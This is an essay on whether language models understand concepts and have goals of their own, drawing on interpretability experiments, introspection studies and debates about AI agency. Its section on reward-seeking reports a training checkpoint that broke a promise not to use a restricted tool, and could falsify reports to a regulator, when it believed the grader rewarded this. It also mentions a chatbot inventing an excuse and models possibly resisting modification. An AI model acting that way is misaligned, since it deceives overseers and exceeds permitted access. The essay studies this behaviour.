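Researchers therefore change a state inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. When the Anthropic team fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of writing that it had no physical form. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but the test is crude because such a large change might disrupt a model in many ways. Making a small change and predicting exactly what the model will do differently is more informative.

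In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Othello players trap each other's discs and flip them to their own colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. The model learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening kept out of the training data.

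Simple probes at first failed to find black and white discs in the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and could read the state of almost every square. When the researchers altered the activations for a single disc, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using its record of the board to choose moves.

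### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding when it brings many descriptions of a thing under one feature, as Claude did with the bridge. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and tracks facts that change. Their main example of tracking is Othello. A model has *principled* understanding when it replaces a store of separate cases with a compact procedure that covers them all.

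These levels can coexist with cruder methods. Nanda's team found that the Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board during the last few moves of a game, perhaps because a shortcut worked well enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask how a model does a particular task, rather than whether it understands in general.

### A network that learns clock arithmetic

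Their main example of the third level is *modular addition*, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums that wrap round at 113, so 55 + 71, which is normally 126, comes to 13. They gave it some of the 12,769 possible sums, kept the rest for testing and never gave it a rule.

The network first memorised the training sums, soon getting all of them right but doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. This happened only when the training included a penalty on large weights, which works against storing thousands of separate answers.

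When the researchers examined the trained network, they found that it was adding angles. For 55 + 71, the method works like this:

1. Treat 113 steps as a full circle, so that one step is about 3.186 degrees. Then 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine. These are −0.997 and 0.083 for 55, and −0.692 and −0.722 for 71.
3. Use the formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. This gives (−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750. A similar formula gives 0.662 for the sine.
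4. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The result is at 41.4 degrees, which is 13 steps, so 13 gets the highest score, 1.

The two angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is the same position on a circle as 41.4 degrees, so the network never has to subtract 113.

One circle isn't precise enough, because 12 and 14 each score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 13, which scores 1. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose there were only two, and the second turned twenty times as fast as the first. On the second circle, 14 is 63.7 degrees from the right answer and scores 0.44. If we add the scores from both circles, 13 gets 2 and the next-highest scorers, 7 and 19, each get 1.87. This widens the margin from 0.002 to 0.13.

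Nanda and colleagues also switched off the parts of the network that add angles, and separately switched off everything else, at different stages of training. They found that the angle-adding parts had formed gradually before the test score jumped, and that the jump came as the network lost its memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz say that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That seems too generous, because a pocket calculator also applies a general rule to new sums, and nobody thinks it understands them. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers gave the calculator its rule while the network learned its own, but that is a difference in how each got its rule. The trained network is just as narrow as the calculator and couldn't, for example, use its circles to tell the time.

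The example does show that training can produce more than a store of memorized examples. Larger models also seem to use general procedures of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, uses similar rotations to detect when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length.

### Good predictions and a nonsensical law of gravity

A network can also predict very well without finding the principle behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated records of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of where a planet would go next scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

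Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. For one sample of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. Each of the other four samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the search method wasn't at fault.

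They also trained Othello networks further to reproduce the whole board, and the networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct. This suggests that a network's record of the board may contain little more than it needs to choose moves. The result is consistent with the earlier experiments, which showed that a network uses such a record to choose moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result to the network's design. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network began training with no information that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes.

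The third change, to how much of the past the network could use, mattered most for the law. When the network could use a hundred earlier positions, its states closely matched the dimensions of an ellipse, the shape Johannes Kepler found for planetary orbits. Its states matched Newton's force, with a score of about 0.999, when it could use only the last two positions. The network that used ellipses predicted better over long stretches, so training for accurate prediction alone did not favor Newton's force.

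So this kind of network can learn states that match the forces. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more, and this choice gave the network part of the answer. They also relied on probes and didn't alter the force states to see whether the predictions changed. By the standard that the Othello researchers met, they haven't yet shown that the network uses these states to make its predictions.

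In 2024 Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have *instrumental knowledge*, an ability to use information to perform tasks, and may recover some of the knowledge of the world that people have. Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied that language models know nothing. One of their objections was that the ability to predict doesn't provide an understanding of causes. Vafa's network supports this objection, since it predicted orbits very accurately without learning the law that governs them. Liu's network makes it harder to claim that prediction could never lead to such an understanding. Neither study affects their other objection, that a language model isn't an agent.

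### When a model can define a concept but not use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in chatbots. Asked about an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme, but then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered correctly that the words didn't rhyme.

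Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a good question will reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand in ways no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding the subject. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Russian story.

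"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then answered questions that required them to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the paper doubles this share so that random guessing gives a rate of 1. For example, a model that defines "slant rhyme" correctly but misjudges 11 of 40 word pairs, or 27.5%, has a rate of 0.55.

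That was also the average rate for recognising examples. The average was 0.40 both for writing new examples and for editing them. Those rates aren't doubled, so 40% of the answers were wrong.

This is good evidence that correctly defining a concept isn't enough to show that a model understands it. It is weaker evidence that models fail in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but giving people the same questions would have been a better test, since plenty of students can define a sunk cost and still misjudge a case.

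The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) included newer models in a related study, *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models Is Shaped by Human Language*. They gave 28 models the positions of a molecule's atoms in different shapes and asked them to rank the shapes by stability. A score of 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than chance. Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly scored near 0, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67. A score of 0.67 means that the model ordered about five in six pairs of shapes correctly.

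Chemists often use the rule of thumb that a molecule's shape is more stable if it has more hydrogen bonds, which are a kind of attraction between parts of the molecule. This rule gave the wrong answer for 90 pairs of shapes, and on those pairs GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72, getting only about one in seven right. The models' explanations often mentioned the strain that made the other shape more stable, and even included measurements of its geometry, but were wrong about how much the strain mattered.

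So newer models can also describe something correctly without being able to use it well. But Semakin and colleagues think human chemists share this weakness, because their textbooks discuss hydrogen bonds far more than strain. If so, people make these mistakes too, unlike the ones Mancoridis and colleagues had in mind. The shortcut also can't explain everything the models got right, because GPT-6 Astra scored 0.62 on a molecule that formed no hydrogen bonds in any of its 30 shapes.

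### Whether a model can notice its own states

People who understand something can often say how they reached an answer. Chatbots also offer such accounts, but they sometimes invent them. For example, one blamed a wrong hash on its "cache". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's report about itself can ever depend on the state it describes.

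Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern for bread. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the planted concept and named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported anything. To count as a success, the model had to report that a concept was planted before mentioning the concept itself, so it couldn't have detected the planting by reading its own reply. Planting a concept also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

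Most attempts failed, sometimes strangely. With "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered "bread" where the word made no sense. When he asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. If he had inserted the pattern for bread beforehand, the model replied that the word was its own. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier states as well as on the text.

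*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how this works in models that anyone can download. After its first stage of training, Google's Gemma 3 answered that it detected a thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not researchers had planted one. Experiments with another model suggest that the ability to tell these cases apart comes from later training on pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma, one group of features responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses a second group, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". Naming the planted thought relies on mostly different parts of the network.

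The model also registers more than its output normally shows. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

This is evidence that some of a model's reports about itself depend on its inner states. But the detection mechanism resembles an alarm that goes off when something is unusual, and it needn't involve a thought about a thought. Lindsey says his evidence for such higher-level states is indirect, and that the model may have made up the feelings it described. The experiments also don't show whether the model understands bread. They are more relevant to whether we could one day rely on a model's account of how it reached an answer.

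### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answer, but in November 2026 a model helped to find one that nobody knew. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number, and the hypothesis limits how large the error can be. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion. The estimate is off by about 3,100, and the hypothesis implies that the error can't be more than about 92,000.

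Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler setting and then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. He says a suggestion from Claude was crucial to a late part of the proof. The published proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

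Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the steps and definitions before it. A program can do this without understanding anything, so having a correct proof is no sign of understanding. But Claude had to find this proof. It can't have copied it, because no text contained it, and nobody could find it by trying steps at random. If understanding means getting new cases right, finding this proof is strong evidence of understanding.

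Two things make the evidence less clear. Alpöge contributed a good deal, so we can't tell from the proof what Claude could have done alone. And a checker makes trial and error much more effective, because it rejects the mistakes. A system that made a thousand bad suggestions for every good one might still succeed, but we would think it understood the problem less well. It would help to know how many failed attempts Claude made.

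The proof also fits poorly with Beckmann and Queloz's highest level of understanding, which requires a compact principle. Code for a proof checker is long because it spells out steps that mathematicians skip. But Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may have no short explanation, or Claude may have found the steps without finding the idea that connects them.

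Some AI proofs are easier to understand. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had managed to make sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. This shows that an AI proof can contain ideas people can follow, though in this case people explained them.

Mathematicians could test Claude's understanding of a proof much as they would test a student's. They could change one assumption and ask which step fails first, or ask where else the main idea would work. A system that had found the proof mostly by trial and error should do badly, while one that answered well would grasp how the parts of the argument connect.

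### Whether a body or a stake would add anything

Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Lin credits language models with substantial functional understanding in limited areas, but none of the embodied, experiential kind. Someone who thinks understanding requires a body could therefore accept the proof and everything researchers have found inside these networks.

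Mathematics is a hard case for the view that understanding requires a living body. People may first learn to count with their fingers, but a prime number has no taste or weight, and being hungry or mortal doesn't seem to help anyone see why there are infinitely many primes. If a system could prove new theorems about primes, explain them and adapt them when the assumptions changed, a critic would have to say what it still didn't understand about primes. Replying that it doesn't care about them would describe its attitude without identifying a gap in its mathematics.

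Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment suggests a better reply. A good mathematician worries about a doubtful step and goes back to it, while Claude could rely on Lean to catch any errors. That would be a weakness in subjects where no program can check the answer, but it would show in Claude's work, so researchers could look for it.

The view is more plausible for subjects about bodies and feelings. A chatbot can explain what hunger does to blood sugar and how hungry people behave, and it may predict both better than most people. But someone who has gone without food also knows how hunger feels, and nothing researchers have found inside a network shows that it knows this too.

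## Whether AI systems have goals of their own

Levent Alpöge wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude helped. Whatever Claude understood, it may have had no goal of its own, just as a telescope has no goal of finding planets. Many writers think no AI system has goals of its own. But some systems now start tasks without being asked, and training can give a model tendencies that neither its users nor its developers wanted.

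### The case that AI is a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) disagrees in *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan argues that an agent plans ahead, acts on intentions, and monitors and examines its own conduct, and that current machines can't do these things. In this view, people set the goals and the machine is a means of reaching them. Margaryan also warns that crediting machines with agency actually gives it to the people who design and control them.

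Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, adds that a chatbot gives different answers to the same question only because its developers built in randomness. If a system doesn't do its job, its makers adjust it, as they would any other machine. Rehak thinks that calling such a system an agent diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that use it for their own purposes.

That warning is fair whether or not AI is a tool. We can hold companies responsible for their systems without first settling whether the systems have goals. A dog has wants of its own, and its owner still has to pay when it bites somebody.

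Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. We don't blame someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure, because the movement doesn't express any commitment of theirs. Keshet thinks a model's output doesn't express a commitment either, because software picks each token partly at random, which isn't choosing. Keshet is right that a random pick isn't a choice, but developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, and we would still have to explain why that token was the most likely. Dogs have goals but aren't morally responsible, so a lack of responsibility doesn't show a lack of goals.

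### Whether AI looks like an agent only to the unskilled

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave suggests that AI looks like an agent to people who don't know how to use it. Someone who burns their hair trying to dry it with a toaster may say that the toaster does whatever it wants, when a better explanation is that they don't know what toasters are for.

Holtgrave also imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints. The results often surprise the painter at first, but with practice the painter learns which commands produce which results. Visitors to the gallery say that the robot made the picture, but the painter, who has mastered the robot, sees it as one more way of putting paint on canvas.

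On this view, users don't need to understand the inside of a neural network, just as photographers don't need to know the physics of their cameras. It doesn't matter that the results vary, because someone who throws dice intends a random result, and the dice aren't a second agent. If an AI system does something its user didn't want, the user hasn't yet learned to handle it.

This explains much of our everyday talk about chatbots, but a thing isn't a mere tool just because someone is skilled at handling it. A shepherd may know which whistle sends a dog left, but the dog still wants to chase the sheep. Holtgrave accepts that a building labourer can be both a tool and an agent, and that we can't plausibly attribute the labourer's failures to a supervisor's lack of know-how. So the labourer must be an agent because of something about the labourer, and we can ask whether a machine has it too.

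### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions that any agent has to meet:

1. *Individuality*: the system produces or at least maintains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. *Normativity*: what it needs in order to keep going gives it its own standards of success and failure.
3. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and it adjusts them to meet those standards.

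Barandiaran and Almendros's model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. This resembles Thompson's argument about precarious living things, but they don't think that self-maintenance has to be chemical. A person's habits also sustain one another. Someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher, for example, has a reason to get a paper right that has nothing to do with nutrition. The third condition excludes cases in which somebody else meets the individual's needs. If a nurse does exactly what a patient needs, the patient isn't the one acting.

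Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People keep it running, and answering a question doesn't change the network. Its standards come from the loss function and people's ratings, and failing to meet them doesn't put it at risk. It responds only when prompted. They grant that a model has more control over what happens next if it can write plans, use tools and build on its own earlier output, but they think it still isn't an agent without standards of its own.

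They call it an automaton, meaning something that carries out complicated operations unaided but can't set its own norms. They also call it "a library-that-talks" because it lets people converse with an enormous body of writing. Its sentences are structured like purposeful speech because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from.

### Agents that start work unprompted

In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can act without being asked. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user has given them access to. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes an early tester whose Dot spotted an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. When a Dot does unprompted research, it can use only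 tools that read information, and it needs the user's approval to buy anything.

A Dot seems closer than a chatbot to being the source of its own actions. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that most AI agents still only react to a request, a schedule or some other event. A proactive agent would also have to judge whether anything needs doing now, and whether to act, ask, wait or keep quiet. Ferreira imagines an assistant that simultaneously receives a critical warning from the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning comes first, unless the assistant learns from the messages that one of the children is on the way to hospital.

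An assistant that got such cases right would be doing more than responding to a trigger. A timer might still start it, but an alarm clock can wake a person without being the source of everything they do that day.

Even so, a Dot doesn't meet Barandiaran and Almendros's third condition, which requires an agent to act by its *own* standards. The invoice mattered to the tester, who presumably wanted to be paid. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo says OpenAI is aiming for assistants that understand "your goals" and help to reach them without waiting for a prompt. The Dot is like the nurse, except that a nurse also has their own reasons for being there. On this definition, a system isn't an agent unless it also meets the second condition, however much initiative it takes.

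The first condition is hard to apply to a Dot. Forlini reports that OpenAI sends a Dot's tasks to different underlying models to save computing power, so a Dot isn't any particular network. Its record of the user's preferences is more likely to be the part that lasts. That record changes with use, so the finding that ChatGPT's activity leaves no trace in ChatGPT doesn't carry over to this kind of agent. If the record shaped what the agent did, and what it did added to the record, the result would be a little like a habit, though the record would mostly contain the user's wishes rather than the agent's own.

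### A model that sided with its grader

The second condition raises the question of whether a system can have any aim that people didn't give it. Developers now train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what users want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

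Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

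Suppose *R* is the share of programs written in a given style. The measure compares the two copies:

gap = *R*(the grader prefers the style, users don't) − *R*(users prefer it, the grader doesn't)

If the first copy used double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting two parties against each other matters because a model told only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing.

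Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow between the early and late stages, whether the other party was users or OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

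In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for the early-stage model were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

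The late-stage model had already broken its promise about as often before the extra training. So the documents didn't make it dishonest, but it became mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The results come from unfinished versions of one model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

### Whether the grader's approval was the model's own goal

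The training made high-scoring behaviour more likely, as reinforcement learning is supposed to do. Rehak could still call the result a malfunction, since the developers wanted a model that served users. But the late-stage model did not behave as if part of it were broken, because its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader did. Højmark and colleagues contrast reward-seeking with a fixed habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. A model with only that habit would keep it whatever it believed about the grader.

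Bennett's test requires a want to unify otherwise unrelated episodes. A choice of quotation marks and a broken promise have little in common except what the grader supposedly preferred, so the late-stage model is a better candidate for having a want than a thermostat is. Holtgrave's explanation also fits this case poorly, because the researchers had plenty of know-how, and they learned what the model was trying to please.

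At a symposium in Montreal, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no desires and only reproduce patterns in language (Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). That may explain why a chatbot *says* it wants something, but it doesn't easily explain why siding with the grader increased during training that rewarded scores instead of imitation.

A purpose that a model inherited from training could still be the model's own, because animals inherited their goals too. Natural selection favoured apes that liked ripe fruit because eating it helped them to leave descendants. But a bonobo that reaches for a fig wants the fig, not descendants, and we don't say that its appetite belongs to natural selection. If goals from an outside source didn't count, animals would have none. Facal reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo similarly warned against holding AI to stricter standards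 than people, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing.

Marion Korosec-Serfaty, another speaker at the symposium, defended Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an inner source of purpose, and artifacts, which get theirs from outside. The distinction fits a hammer, but the model's makers didn't intend its purpose. They built the grader to measure good work and didn't mean the model to pursue high scores against their wishes. Similarly, a teacher sets exams so that pupils will learn history, but a pupil may end up working only for the marks. The wish for marks is the pupil's own, even though the examiner decides what earns them.

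A bonobo that finds no food suffers and eventually starves. If a model gets a low score, training changes some of its numbers, but nobody has shown that this is bad for the model. The model may therefore have a goal in Dennett and Bennett's sense, a pattern that predicts what it will do, without anything being good or bad for it.

It is also unclear what the goal was. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. They could test this by teaching a model that the grader still gives scores but that the scores no longer affect anything. The model should keep trying to please the grader if it values approval for its own sake, and if it stops, it was probably after something else.

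Facal reports that Clémence Bergerot applied criteria much like Barandiaran and Almendros's to reinforcement learning and found rudimentary forms of all three. She considered these forms limited, partly because designers specify the goals. The o3 study weakens that reason, because designers specify the reward but the model may come to pursue something else.

### Machines that could die

If what machines lack is a stake in what happens to them, engineers might try to give them one. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose machines with two features that they take from Heidegger. The machine would be part of its surroundings, so that events could damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that controls it. It would also drift towards a state from which it couldn't recover, unless it kept working to prevent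 this. Nobody would reset a machine that reached this state, whereas in most reinforcement learning a program that "dies" starts again.

Such a machine would need to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this by *empowerment*, which in the simplest case is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes a machine can bring about. A robot that can reach eight places has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it breaks down permanently, its empowerment is 0, because everything it tries has the same outcome.

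They expect care for others to develop from the same drive. A machine that depends on others can do more if they stay healthy and able to act, so it has a reason to protect them. Eventually it might treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. They say its own condition and that of others would then matter to it because of how it exists, "not as an externally imposed value".

A need can be real even if designers imposed the whole arrangement that creates it. People bred dairy cows to give far more milk than a calf drinks, for example, and those cows need regular milking. This doesn't show that an artificial system can have needs, because cows were already living animals that could suffer.

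A better way to tell real needs from imitation ones is to remove the signal and see whether the need remains. Suppose a computer game deletes a character when its energy counter reaches zero. Without the counter, the character would carry on, whereas an animal that lost its sense of hunger would still starve. A robot without a battery gauge still runs flat, but its need for power is weak because somebody can recharge it. If running flat destroyed the robot for good, that need would be as real as many needs of living things, although the robot might not feel anything.

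The step from need to caring about others is more doubtful. Farmers looked after horses while they needed them to pull ploughs, and kept far fewer once they had tractors. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that cooperation benefits agents mainly when they depend on one another enough, and a very capable machine might not depend on people for long. They outline a way to study the idea but haven't tested it. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that today's systems may be safer because they aren't agents, since something that can set its own norms can also revolt.

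### Neither tools nor agents

Several writers think that tool or agent is a false choice. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models don't think as we do but aren't like hammers or thermometers either. They learn from human writing and influence what people notice and do by filtering, ranking and producing text. Noller therefore treats them as part of extended human agency. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a similar case, in which automatic completion produces a sentence in a writer's own style and the writer accepts it as theirs without having written it.

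This is a good description of how people work with the systems, but it doesn't settle whether the systems have goals of their own. A secretary can finish an employer's sentences and still have separate goals. The description also doesn't fit the late-stage o3 model, which often favored the grader over its users and so hardly extended their agency.

Ferreira sorts agents by *mandate*, an authorisation to act for somebody who can withdraw it. A coding agent working for a developer is delegated. A program that plays games against itself is autonomous, even if people gave it the goal of winning. A personal assistant with a standing mandate is "symbiotic", a special case of delegation. This classification helps to work out who must answer for an agent's behaviour, and separates that question from where the agent's goals came from. But Ferreira also says that a system can lose its agency by drifting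 outside its mandate. That can't be right in general, because an employee who steals from the till is still acting.

Facal reports that Sebo prefers to distinguish levels of agency. Minimal agency is adaptive, goal-directed behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to examine and revise them. These levels are more useful than one category halfway between tools and agents, because they make us specify which ability we mean. But they work best when each ability builds on the one before, as is mostly the case in living things. A bean plant needs light, but experiments haven't shown that it pursues anything by varied means. The late-stage o3 model pursued a grader's approval in quite different tasks, although as far as anyone knows it didn't need that approval.
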